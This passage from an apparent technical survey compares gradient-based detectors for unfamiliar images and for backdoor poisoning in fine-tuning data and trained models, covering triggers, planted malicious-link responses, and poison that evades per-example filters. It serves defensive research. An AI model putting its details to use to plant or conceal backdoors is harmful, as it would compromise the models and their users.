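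Lee and colleagues later partly answered this criticism. In their MNIST experiment, gradient sizes separated digits from unfamiliar images, while activation sizes and losses overlapped. They then trained a small detector on the gradient norms of all layers. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was 0.999 on house numbers, compared with 0.957 for the energy score. But on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training data, its AUROC was 0.858, below the 0.877 for the model's largest class probability. Because the detector was also trained on examples from the unfamiliar collection it was tested on, while the largest class probability needs no training, its good results don't show how much of the advantage came from the gradients.

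### Standings on benchmarks

GradNorm's original results have not carried over well to broader tests. *OpenOOD v1.5* compares it with other post-hoc detectors, which work on a finished model without retraining it. The benchmark separates near from far unfamiliar images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near images are photographs of other objects, and the far ones are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the benchmark grouped the collections according to how difficult detectors found them, so the lower scores on near images there are partly a matter of definition. The table gives AUROCs:

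| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 0.549 | 0.576 | 0.730 | 0.903 |
| Largest class probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy score | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |

On CIFAR-10, GradNorm ranks 19th of 20 post-hoc detectors for both near and far images. On ImageNet, it ranks 6th of 19 for far images and 13th for near ones. ASH is the best detector for far ImageNet images, with a score of 0.957. It removes and rescales some of the network's activations.

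The CIFAR-10 results also contradict those of Huang and colleagues, who reported an average AUROC of 0.931 on four far collections, three of which are in the benchmark. They used a ResNet-20, while the benchmark used a ResNet-18. Lee and colleagues tested GradNorm on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.594 for house numbers, close to the benchmark's average for far images. The network therefore seems to matter a great deal, although the training procedures may also have differed.

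These failures complicate Adam's concession that gradients can catch obvious out-of-distribution patterns. GradNorm detects far images only slightly better than guessing, even though a handwritten digit looks nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. Adam's planted sentences are an easier case in one respect, because each has a target, the next token, that the model can get badly wrong, while a photograph at test time has no such target.

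How well a detector works depends on the training recipe, even when the architecture stays the same. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. It lists GradNorm among the weaker detectors and reports that GradNorm had its best or near-best results on the version trained with the original recipe. The choice of detector alone explained 7% of the variation in AUROC, its interaction with the model explained 21%, and the kind of unfamiliar data explained 34%. All detectors struggled most with images similar to the training data.

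Newer training recipes raise accuracy with techniques such as MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportion. Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularization of this kind compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. GradNorm should be vulnerable to this because it relies on familiar images having large features and predictions far from uniform.

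*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports a benchmark in which the ranking of detectors depends on neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier to give all images of a class nearly the same final features. Gradient scores are more competitive when collapse is weaker, while scores based on class prototypes or decision boundaries do better when it is stronger. For convolutional networks, the type used in all the experiments above, scores that compare the leading classes with one another are strongest on near images, and scores based on the geometry of the features become more competitive as the images become less familiar.

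Some newer gradient methods do not rely on gradient size. *GradOrth* (2023) projects an image's gradient onto a subspace computed once from the trained network. It reports a false positive rate of 33.67% on the Places scenes with a ResNet trained on ImageNet, second only to a version of ASH. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) examines the gradients that would strengthen the predicted class at points around an image. These gradients point in similar directions around familiar images but conflict around unfamiliar ones. GradNorm's poor standing is therefore evidence against only one way of using gradients.

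### Unfamiliar images with confident predictions

Classifiers are often confident about images unlike those they learned from, contrary to the assumption behind GradNorm. If an unfamiliar photograph and a familiar one both get the prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), their residuals are the same whichever target the detector uses, so only the size of the features can distinguish them.

Feature size can also make the error worse. Suppose the last layer has no bias terms and an unfamiliar image strongly activates features that the network associates with one class. Doubling the feature vector doubles every logit:

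| Quantity | Original features | Doubled features |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the features (sum of absolute values) | 5 | 10 |
| Logits | (2, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| Probability of the predicted class | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Gradient norm, uniform target | 4.5 | 12.6 |
| Gradient norm, predicted class as target | 2.1 | 0.7 |

A large gradient suggests a familiar image when the target is uniform, and a small gradient suggests one when the target is the predicted class. Doubling an image's features therefore makes it score as more familiar whichever target is used, although the result may only be a more extreme version of something the network has never learned.

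GradNorm is especially likely to mistake an out-of-distribution image for an in-distribution one when the image resembles the training data. A dog breed missing from the training set shares fur, ears and a muzzle with the breeds in it, so a photograph of that breed can produce both large features and a confident prediction. Larger models may add to the problem. When Huang and colleagues made a 101-layer ResNet three times as wide, GradNorm's average false positive rate rose from 55.8% to 66.2%.

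Detectors based on confidence also wrongly flag familiar images that are difficult to classify. In the experiments of Krumpl and colleagues, the largest class probability separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified familiar ones with an AUROC of only 0.677. GRAM, which uses statistics of the features in many layers, reached 0.897 in both comparisons. GradNorm's output term also measures confidence, so it should share some of this weakness.

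A detector that compares an image's features with those of the training images can catch a confident error if the features lie in a region with few training examples, even if their size is ordinary. But a network may produce almost exactly the same final features for a new breed of dog as for a breed in its training set. The predictions and last-layer gradients would then be almost the same too, so a detector would need information from earlier layers or the image itself to tell the breeds apart.

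## Poisoned examples in the data used to fine-tune language models

Fine-tuning data for language models often includes examples that strangers wrote or collected, so an attacker can plant a backdoor by adding poisoned ones. Each example pairs a prompt with a target response. Because it has a target, which an unlabelled photograph lacks, a defender can compute its ordinary loss gradient. The defender can do this before training on any of the data, while the residuals of the planted responses are still large.

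The trojans in the TinyStories experiment were a few separate sentences. An attack on fine-tuning data more often uses hundreds of examples that share a trigger and train the model to behave the same way. Two gradient filters find them almost perfectly on most of the datasets in their tests, but the poisoned examples in those tests are conspicuous.

### Scoring the shape of a gradient

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, describe a filter that uses only the output layer, the matrix that turns the model's last internal signal into a score for every token in its vocabulary. For a text with $T$ tokens to predict, the gradient of this matrix is

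$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - e_{y_t})\, h_t^\top ,$$

where $p_t - e_{y_t}$ is the residual at position $t$ and $h_t$ is the signal entering the layer there. To save computation, GradSentry keeps only the first eighth of the rows and columns. For Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, this leaves a block covering 4,000 of the 32,000 tokens.

The next step is a singular value decomposition, which writes the block as a sum of outer products in mutually perpendicular directions. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the sizes of these pieces, and their squares add up to the squared norm of the block. GradSentry takes the 16 largest, converts them to shares of their total, and computes the normalized entropy of the shares:

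$$q_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{16} \sigma_l}, \qquad \bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16} \sum_{j=1}^{16} q_j \log q_j .$$

The score $\bar H$ is 0 when the whole gradient lies along one direction and 1 when it is spread evenly over 16 directions. GradSentry flags examples with high scores.

Multiplying a gradient by 100 multiplies every singular value by 100 but leaves each value's share of their sum unchanged, so the score does not depend on the gradient's size. It can therefore disagree with the norm. In a small example with four singular values, (8, 1, 0.5, 0.5) gives a norm of 8.1 and a normalized entropy of 0.51, while (3, 2.5, 2.5, 2) gives a norm of 5.0 and an entropy of 0.99. A detector based on the norm would flag the first gradient, and GradSentry would flag the second.

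To choose a threshold automatically, GradSentry smooths the histogram of scores into a curve, finds the peaks nearest to 0 and to 1, and places the threshold at the lowest point between them. If the curve has no two clear peaks, it uses 0.7. GradSentry scores each example independently, but the threshold usually depends on the whole dataset.

### Results on question answering

Zhao and colleagues tested the filter with Llama-2-7B on four question-and-answer datasets, each with 3,401 to 5,000 training examples. They poisoned 10% of the examples using one of four triggers: rare tokens, a fixed sentence, several words in different parts of the prompt, or a rewriting of the prompt in the style of the Bible. Every poisoned response ended by telling the reader to click a malicious link.

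GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. Its F1 was above 97% on three of the datasets but only 70% to 73% on the fourth, WebQA, which means that 42% to 46% of the examples it removed there were clean. For the rare-token trigger on WebQA, it removed about 270 clean examples along with the 340 poisoned ones. Accuracy on ordinary WebQA questions still stayed within two percentage points of that of a model trained without any filter. Filtering removed the backdoor completely, whereas the attacks succeeded 50% to 99.5% of the time without a defence.

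GradSentry also kept its perfect recall when Zhao and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples from 1% to 90%. Its average F1 was only 82% when the share was 5% or less, because the same number of false positives lowers precision more when there are fewer poisoned examples.

The choice of layer makes a large difference. In a comparison on Llama-2-7B, the output layer gave an F1 of 99.8%, and the best matrix in the last few layers came close. The best matrix from the middle of the network gave only 18.2%, the same score a filter gets by flagging everything when 10% of the data is poisoned. Its entropies did separate most poisoned examples from clean ones, and it would have reached 95.4% with an ideal threshold, but the automatic threshold failed. In the first layer, no matrix got above 54% even with an ideal threshold. Many people fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds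 small matrices to a model and trains only those. These matrices also gave poor results, and the best reached 67% with an ideal threshold.

### Clustering gradients instead

GradSentry's choice of layer comes from GraCeFul, a filter that Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*. GraCeFul also starts from each example's output-layer gradient, but it then compares the examples with one another. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the gradient matrix as a sum of wave patterns, and keeps the slowest-varying eighth in each direction. Principal component analysis, which summarizes data along its main directions of variation, reduces the result to 32 numbers per example. The filter sorts the examples into two clusters by the cosine similarity of these vectors, which ignores their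 lengths, and discards the smaller cluster.

Wu and colleagues chose the cosine transform because earlier work had found that models learn backdoors faster than ordinary behaviour in frequency space. It is not clear what a low frequency means here, because neighbouring rows of the output matrix belong to tokens whose numbering is largely arbitrary. The transform may serve mainly as compression. GradSentry takes the same corner of the matrix without the transform, so it keeps the values for particular tokens instead of a coarse summary of all of them, and it still works.

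Zhao and colleagues ran both filters on the same data. The ranges cover the four triggers, and the last two columns come from a separate test in which none of the data was poisoned:

| Dataset | GradSentry, F1 | GraCeFul, recall | GraCeFul, F1 | Clean data kept by GradSentry | Clean data kept by GraCeFul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 70–73% | 89–90% | 94–95% | 89.4% | 52.5% |
| FreebaseQA | 99.8–99.9% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 95.7% |
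| CoQA | 99.6–99.7% | 99–100% | 99.5–100% | 99.9% | 77.6% |
| NQ | 97.4–97.7% | 98–99.6% | 99.2–99.8% | 99.4% | 91.7% |

GraCeFul has the better F1 on WebQA because it removes almost no clean examples, but it misses about one poisoned example in ten. In the original tests by Wu and colleagues, which used three of the triggers, roughly 40 poisoned WebQA examples got past the filter, but the attack no longer worked after fine-tuning on the remaining data.

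Clustering can discard many good examples when the data contains no poison. GraCeFul always splits the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller one, and on an unpoisoned WebQA dataset this removed nearly half the examples. GradSentry kept 97.2% of the clean data on average, although it discarded about 360 good examples on WebQA. GraCeFul also relies on the poisoned examples being a minority. If they make up more than half of the data, the smaller cluster is likely to be the clean one.

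### The link in every poisoned response

The four attacks differ only in their triggers. All of them teach the model to add the same sentence with the same link, and both filters probably respond mainly to that sentence. On each dataset, GradSentry's F1 varied by less than four points between triggers, even though one trigger is a few odd tokens and another changes the style of the whole prompt. For GraCeFul, the repeated sentence adds a similar component to every poisoned gradient, which should pull these examples into one cluster whatever the trigger is.

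Zhao and colleagues explain the high entropy differently. They suggest that a clean example mostly reinforces directions the pretrained model already uses, while a poisoned example has to preserve normal behaviour and also connect the trigger to the response, which spreads the gradient over more directions. This is plausible, but they did not rule out the simpler explanation that poisoned responses are longer. If the loss covers only the response, as is common in this kind of fine-tuning, then $G$ is a sum of one outer product per response token and cannot have more nonzero singular values than there are tokens. The normalized entropy of a four-token answer is therefore at most $\log 4 / \log 16 = 0.5$. Many answers to trivia questions are about that short, and adding a sentence with a link makes them several times longer.

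This would also explain the false alarms on WebQA if many of its clean answers are long. One could test it by adding an equally long but harmless sentence to some clean answers and checking whether GradSentry flags them. If it did, the filter would be detecting long answers in a dataset of short ones. Every poisoned response contains the same phrase, so a simple count of repeated phrases would also be a useful baseline. Neither study includes this comparison or reports how well the gradient norm does on the same data.

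### A short trigger and a small change

A third study used poison that takes up much less of each response. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three language models with seven or eight billion parameters on 5,000 general instruction-response pairs. In 250 of them, they put a two-letter trigger at the start of the prompt and changed the sentiment of the response. In the paper's examples, this change is a stock insult inserted into an otherwise normal answer. A person would notice the insult at once, but the clean and poisoned examples are otherwise very similar. After fine-tuning, the trigger produced the planted behaviour more than 99% of the time.

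The researchers then took a prompt and an undesirable response, and ranked the training examples by how much each seemed to have contributed to that response. Most of the existing methods they tried compare the parameter gradient of a training example with that of the bad response. The researchers scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.05 for a random one when 5% of the data is poisoned. Seven versions of these methods scored between 0.038 and 0.113 across the three models, little or no better than chance.

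The paper's own method, Representation Gradient Tracing (RepT), scored about 1.0 on all three models. RepT also uses a gradient, but takes it with respect to the model's internal signals instead of its parameters. For each example, it joins the vector of internal signals at the last token of the prompt to the gradient of the loss with respect to the signals at the first token of the response. It then ranks training examples by the cosine similarity between their joined vectors and that of the bad response. The prompt vector may account for much of the score on this task, because both the bad prompt and the poisoned prompts contain the trigger, and a model that has learned to react to the trigger probably represents its presence by the end of the prompt.

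GradSentry and these ranking methods were solving different problems, so their results don't establish that parameter gradients catch obvious poison and miss subtle poison. A ranking method needs a known bad output to start from, while a filter such as GradSentry has to find examples that look unusual by themselves. The ranking methods also took gradients from models that had already learned the backdoor, and they used the gradients of the LoRA adapters, which were poor for finding poison in GradSentry's comparison of layers too.

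Li and colleagues repeated the test with 250 openly harmful requests and answers among 4,750 ordinary ones, using the same models and the same kind of adapters. The best parameter-gradient method scored between 0.59 and 0.73, depending on the model, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for the backdoor. Since the proportion of poison was the same, this is decent evidence that parameter gradients are worse at detecting poisoned examples that resemble clean ones.

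The proportion of each response that is poisoned probably contributes to this difference. If the malicious link adds 12 tokens to a normal answer of 4, three quarters of the terms in the gradient come from the poison. If an insult adds 4 tokens to an answer of 96, only 4% of the terms do, and the rest look like those of any other answer on the same subject.

Li and colleagues found that longer responses tend to have smaller gradient norms, because the gradient is an average over tokens and their contributions partly cancel. A ranking by norm would therefore favour short responses whether or not they were poisoned. Normalizing the gradients in TracIn, one of the ranking methods, raised its score for harmful data on Llama-2-7B from 0.12 to 0.33. Its score for the backdoor rose only from 0.06 to 0.08, so removing the effect of gradient size was not enough to detect the backdoor reliably.

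### How a shared trigger can leave small gradients

A poisoned example can have a small gradient even when its trigger is obvious, because the model may learn the trigger as a general pattern early in training. Suppose the trigger acts through a single parameter $w$ that raises the score of the planted response, and $m$ of the $n$ training examples contain it. A training step of size $\eta$ on the average loss changes this parameter by about

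$$\Delta w = \eta\, \frac{m}{n}\, r ,$$

where $r$ is the error that remains on each poisoned example. For a pattern that occurs in only one example, $m = 1$. At first, then, a model learns a trigger shared by 250 examples 250 times as fast as it learns a peculiarity of one. As $w$ grows, the error falls on all 250 at once, and each of them ends up with a small residual although the model has not memorized any of them individually.

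Earlier research on image classifiers also found this pattern. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested nine attacks, each poisoning 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images. For all nine, the average loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and for six, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. Networks learn random wrong labels late, by contrast, because those labels share no pattern. Ranking images by gradient size after two epochs may therefore find the mislabelled ones, but would place most of these poisoned images near the bottom.

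The same study found that simply flagging the examples with the lowest loss fails for two reasons. Some poisoned images still have a high loss, and missing even a small fraction of the poisoned images can preserve the backdoor, since several attacks work with as few as 50 or 100. Many clean images also have a low loss after about 20 epochs. To widen the gap between the losses of clean and poisoned images, the researchers reversed the gradient step early in training for any image whose loss fell below 0.5. This held most clean images near that value, while the model fitted the poisoned ones so quickly that their loss still fell below it. The researchers then set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss and trained the model to unlearn them.

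*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) showed that gradient-based methods can miss influential training examples when their losses are low. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained networks to classify 10,000 photographs as frogs or airplanes, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane" to the training data. Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while networks trained with them always answered "airplane". The 150 zeros caused this behaviour, but none of the standard gradient-based methods consistently ranked them among the five most influential examples, because their losses were generally several orders of magnitude below those of the photographs and their gradients were correspondingly small.

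A handwritten zero among colour photographs is about as obvious as an out-of-distribution pattern can be, so this experiment limits the idea in *Interpreting Complexity* that gradients suffice to detect such trojans. They may suffice before training, but once the network has learned the shared pattern, the usual rule that large gradients are suspicious ranks clean examples above poisoned ones.

Hammoudeh and Lowd fixed the problem by dividing each gradient by its length before comparing it with others, which improved the area under the precision-recall curve by a factor of up to 25. The direction of the small gradients was still informative. However, small gradients cannot fully explain the failures on the two-letter trigger, because LESS, one of the ranking methods used there, already compares only directions and still scored at most 0.113.

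### Using direction after training

For images, a detector can avoid the residual by using the gradient of a logit, which does not contain it. *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AGPD, which first trains a network on the suspicious data, including any poisoned images. For each training image, it then takes the gradient of the labelled class's logit with respect to the network's activations, the internal signals at a given layer.

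AGPD compares only the directions of these gradients. Suppose an attacker has taught a network to classify any image with a certain patch as an airplane. The images labelled "airplane" then include real airplanes and patched images of other things, and the network produces the same label for the two groups in different ways. Yuan and colleagues found that gradient directions vary more within such a class than within ordinary ones. AGPD uses this to identify the target class, then repeatedly removes the images whose gradient directions differ most from that of a known clean image.

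Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, AGPD found 96.7% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the clean ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, it found 99.9% across eight attacks. AGPD needs a small trusted set of clean images. The main tests used ten per class, but one per class was often enough. AGPD also requires training a network on the poisoned data before the data can be cleaned. For a large language model, this would take far more computation than scoring the data in advance. These results support using gradient direction and gradients without the residual, but they give no evidence about the norm of a parameter gradient.

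The same tests show that networks do not learn every trigger early. On CIFAR-10, the low-loss method of *Anti-Backdoor Learning* found 90% of the images poisoned with a simple patch, but only 0.2% of those in an attack whose trigger varies from image to image. Yuan and colleagues explain that networks need more epochs to connect a varying trigger with its label, so the loss on these images does not fall early. On Tiny ImageNet, the method found 73% of the images in the same kind of attack, so how quickly a network learns a trigger also depends on the dataset.

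GradSentry and AGPD also remained largely effective against poisoned data designed to evade them, but the tests did not cover every strategy an informed attacker could use.

### Poison that does little on its own

All of these filters assume that poisoned examples differ detectably from clean ones. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a poison whose effect depends on the clean data around it. They told a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers in response to prompts that mentioned a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained numbers but no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these examples alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the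 time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, the name always occurs together with the number task, so the model can attribute the hidden tendency towards German to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the tendency, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They express this in a simple regression model, in which the fraction of the trait that appears when a conversation contains the name is

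$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)} .$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ is the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively, through training. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, and with $q = 1$, the formula gives 3% for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 76% after adding the 100,000 clean ones. Clean data from an unrelated task has $q = 0$ and doesn't help. This matches the experiment, in which the German answers disappeared when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists.

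The study did not test gradient filters, but it shows a limit in how they work. An example's gradient before training depends only on the example and the starting model. GradSentry would therefore give each of the 5,000 lists the same entropy with or without the clean data, although the lists are nearly harmless in one case and plant a backdoor in the other. It might still flag them in both cases if their gradients were unusual, but there is little reason to expect that. The poisoned and clean lists have the same format and come from the same model, and neither contains a strange response like the malicious link. Detecting this kind of poison may require comparing groups of examples. Removing the names from all the prompts eliminated the German answers in all nine settings that Clarke and colleagues tried, even though the number lists remained in the data.

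## Backdoored models examined through correlated loss traces

Someone who downloads a finished model cannot filter its training data, but may still want to know whether the model reached a particular answer in the normal way. The TinyStories and MNIST experiments scored each loss trace by itself, while later work compares traces in pairs. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, the random parameter changes of SGLD should raise and lower their losses together.

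### The loss kernel

Adam and colleagues call the table of these pairwise comparisons the loss kernel. Its entry for two examples $z$ and $z'$ is the covariance of their losses over the sampled parameters, and dividing by the two standard deviations turns it into a correlation:

$$K(z, z') = \mathrm{Cov}_\theta\big[\ell(\theta; z),\, \ell(\theta; z')\big], \qquad R(z, z') = \frac{K(z, z')}{\sqrt{K(z, z)\, K(z', z')}} .$$

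For example, the traces $(0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$ and $(0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1)$ have a correlation of 0.22. An example's entry with itself, $K(z, z)$, is the variance of its trace.

Adam and colleagues prove that the covariance is exactly zero when two groups of examples depend on separate sets of parameters, because the sampler then moves the two sets independently. They acknowledge that real networks rarely separate their mechanisms this completely, but in their arithmetic network, the covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero and those within each task were much larger. For an image classifier trained on ImageNet, the photographs with the most strongly correlated losses often shared a texture, shape or colour, and a map of the correlations separated animals from objects and dogs from birds.

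The same covariance also measures influence, as Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. Giving a training example slightly more weight in the loss shifts the distribution of sampled parameters, which changes the expected loss on any other example. The rate of change is minus the covariance of the two losses. If the covariance is 0.2, giving the training example 1% more weight lowers the other example's expected loss by about 0.002. Unlike ordinary influence functions, the covariance doesn't require inverting the Hessian, which is usually impossible for a neural network because many parameter changes have no effect on the loss.

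### Flagging inputs that no trusted example explains

Keenan and colleagues turned this into a detector. They assume that the defender has a trusted set of inputs on which the model behaves normally, and they split it in two. One part drives the sampler, and the other serves as a reference. The detector then works as follows:

1. Run the model on every reference input and every test input, and record its answer as the label. For a language model, this is the text it generates.
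2. Run SGLD from the trained parameters, using only the first part of the trusted set to compute the gradient steps.
3. After each step, compute the loss on every reference and test input with the recorded labels.
4. Correlate each test input's trace with every reference trace.
5. Average the correlations and flag the test inputs with the lowest averages.

The recorded label matters because nobody has checked the test inputs. Suppose a trigger makes a classifier call a ship an airplane. The trace for the label "airplane" shows which parameters support the answer the model gave. If the ship's loss rises and falls with the losses of real airplanes, the model probably classifies it by the same mechanism. If not, another mechanism may be responsible.

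For image classifiers, the researchers also tried averaging the correlations within each class and keeping the highest average, since the loss trace of a normal airplane image only has to resemble those of other airplanes. Another variant replaces the correlation with the concordance coefficient, which falls when two traces differ in mean or variance. This helps because triggered inputs tend to have higher and more variable losses during sampling. For example, two perfectly correlated traces with equal means but standard deviations of 0.3 and 1 have a concordance of only 0.55.

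### Trace covariance as a product of gradients

To first order, the covariance of two traces depends only on the two gradients and the curvature of the trusted loss. Let $L$ be the total loss on the examples that drive the sampler, $H$ its Hessian at the trained parameters $\theta^*$, and $\Delta = \theta - \theta^*$. The sampler's target distribution is

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\!\big(-\beta L(\theta) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2} \lVert \Delta \rVert^2\big),$$

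where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature and $\gamma$ the strength of the spring. If $\theta^*$ is a minimum, $L$ is approximately a constant plus $\tfrac12 \Delta^\top H \Delta$. The distribution is then a Gaussian centred on $\theta^*$ with covariance matrix $\Sigma = (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}$. Near $\theta^*$, an example with gradient $g$ has a loss of about $\ell(\theta^*) + g^\top \Delta$, so for two examples

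$$K(z, z') \approx g^\top (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1} g' .$$

This is the classical influence formula, apart from its sign and the factor $\beta$, with $\gamma$ added to keep the matrix invertible. Setting $z' = z$ gives the variance of a single trace. If $v_i$ are the directions of curvature and $\lambda_i$ their curvatures,

$$K(z, z) \approx \sum_i \frac{(v_i^\top g)^2}{\beta\lambda_i + \gamma} .$$

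Without the denominators, this sum would be the squared gradient norm. The variance of a trace is therefore a reweighted squared gradient norm, with less weight on directions in which the trusted loss changes sharply and more on directions in which it is flat.

Suppose there are only two directions, with damped curvatures $\beta\lambda_i + \gamma$ of 100 and 1. A clean example has the gradient $(3, 0)$ and a triggered one has $(0, 1)$. Their norms are 3 and 1, so a detector based on gradient norm flags the clean example. Their trace variances are $9/100 = 0.09$ and $1/1 = 1$, so a detector based on trace variance flags the triggered one. The covariance of the two traces is zero.

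The zero, however, does not come from the reweighting. These gradients are perpendicular to begin with, and an ordinary cosine similarity would also be zero. The reweighting only matters when gradients overlap, and it can help or hurt:

| Two gradients | Cosine similarity | Trace correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted (3, 0) and clean (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Trusted (3, 0) and triggered (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
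| Trusted (3, 0.1) and triggered (1, 1) | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Trusted (3, 1) and clean (3, −1) | 0.80 | −0.83 |

In the third row, the triggered example shares some of the trusted example's sharp direction, and the reweighting makes the difference between them clearer. In the last row, two normal examples each have a small peculiarity in the flat direction, which the reweighting magnifies until the clean example looks more suspicious than the triggered ones. Trace correlations should therefore work best when normal inputs vary little in the flat directions.

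Dividing by the standard deviations also removes the size of each gradient, much as Hammoudeh and Lowd's normalization did. Gradient size can mislead because a backdoored model may give its planted answer very confidently, and the small gradient would then make the triggered input look especially normal.

### What the approximation leaves out

The derivation assumes that the model is at a minimum of the trusted loss and that the sampled parameters follow a Gaussian distribution. Keenan and colleagues note that the Gaussian approximation isn't strictly valid for neural networks, and they offer the result as geometric intuition. It also leaves out the curvature of each example's own loss. Kreer and colleagues derive the next term of the covariance, which with the damping included is

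$$\tfrac12\, \mathrm{tr}\big(H_z\, \Sigma\, H_{z'}\, \Sigma\big),$$

where $H_z$ and $H_{z'}$ are the Hessians of the two losses. Two examples with perpendicular gradients can therefore still have correlated traces if their losses curve upwards in the same directions.

For confidently fitted examples, the effect of all the higher-order terms can be worked out exactly in a simple case. When the margin $m$ is large, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$. Suppose that sampling gives the margins of two examples a Gaussian distribution with the same standard deviation $s$ and a correlation of $\rho$. The correlation of their losses is then

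$$\frac{e^{\rho s^2} - 1}{e^{s^2} - 1} .$$

For small $s$, the loss correlation is approximately $\rho$, as the first-order formula predicts. For $s = 2$, a margin correlation of 0.9 becomes a loss correlation of 0.66, and one of 0.5 becomes 0.12. Larger parameter changes therefore widen the gap in loss correlation between inputs that share nearly all of a mechanism and inputs that share half of it. They also make the losses heavy-tailed, so the sampler needs more steps to estimate the correlation accurately.

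The sampler settings determine the amount of reweighting. In their image experiments, Keenan and colleagues multiplied the average loss by 100 and used a spring strength of 10,000. The damped curvature of a direction is then $100\lambda + 10{,}000$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature of the average loss. A direction with $\lambda = 1$ gets almost the same weight as a flat one, and $\lambda$ has to reach 100 before the weight falls by half. With their language-model settings, it has to reach 5,000. Few directions are likely to be that sharp. If so, the first-order trace correlation is nearly the same as the cosine similarity of the two gradients, and anything the traces add must come from the higher-order terms. The match wouldn't be exact, because their sampler also adapts its step size to each parameter.

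Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, had the same difficulty when estimating learning coefficients for Pythia-1B. With a standard spring strength, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. With a spring strong enough to preserve the predictions, the spring determined where the parameters went and the loss had almost no effect. They argue that the only way to tell whether such estimates add anything to the curvature is to compute the curvature too, so they evaluated a curvature-only approximation on the same sampled parameters. Nobody has published the equivalent check for trace-based backdoor detection.

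### Backdoors in flat directions

Keenan and colleagues expect a triggered input's gradient to differ from a clean one's because a backdoor has to leave ordinary predictions intact, or routine testing would expose it. Changing the parameters in a sharp direction damages ordinary predictions, so the backdoor should lie in the flat directions.

The experiment used a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to compute the whole Hessian. The network was trained to classify shrunken MNIST digits, then trained further to answer "0" whenever a faint noise pattern covered the image. With the Hessian's eigenvectors ordered from sharpest to flattest, capturing 90% of the squared gradient length took 208 directions for clean images and 1,605 for triggered ones. The parameter change that installed the backdoor also lay mostly in flat directions.

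The contrast is moderate, since 1,605 directions are still only the sharpest 13%. The researchers also showed that detection requires the squared ratio of clean to triggered inputs' correlations with trusted data to exceed 1. They measured it at 1.15, so the clean correlation would be only about 7% higher. That calculation assumes that all gradients agree in sign along every direction. In the actual network, clean gradients agreed with trusted ones more often than triggered gradients did, which should widen the gap. Adding the backdoor after clean training may also have pushed it into directions that the first stage left free, and a network trained on poisoned data from the start might encode it differently.

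### Image classifiers

The main image test used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers, with seven attacks and four datasets. The attacks ranged from a blended picture to a slight warping of the image, and attackers had poisoned 5% of the training data. The benchmark's defence rating combines the reduction in the attack's success rate with any loss of accuracy on clean images:

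$$\mathrm{DER} = \tfrac12 \big(1 + \text{reduction in attack success} - \text{loss of clean accuracy}\big).$$

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect defence against an attack that always works scores 1. For detectors, flagging a clean image counts as an error on it. The table gives averages over the attacks:

| Dataset | Best rival on that dataset | Mean correlation | Best class correlation | Best class concordance | Offline |
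|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
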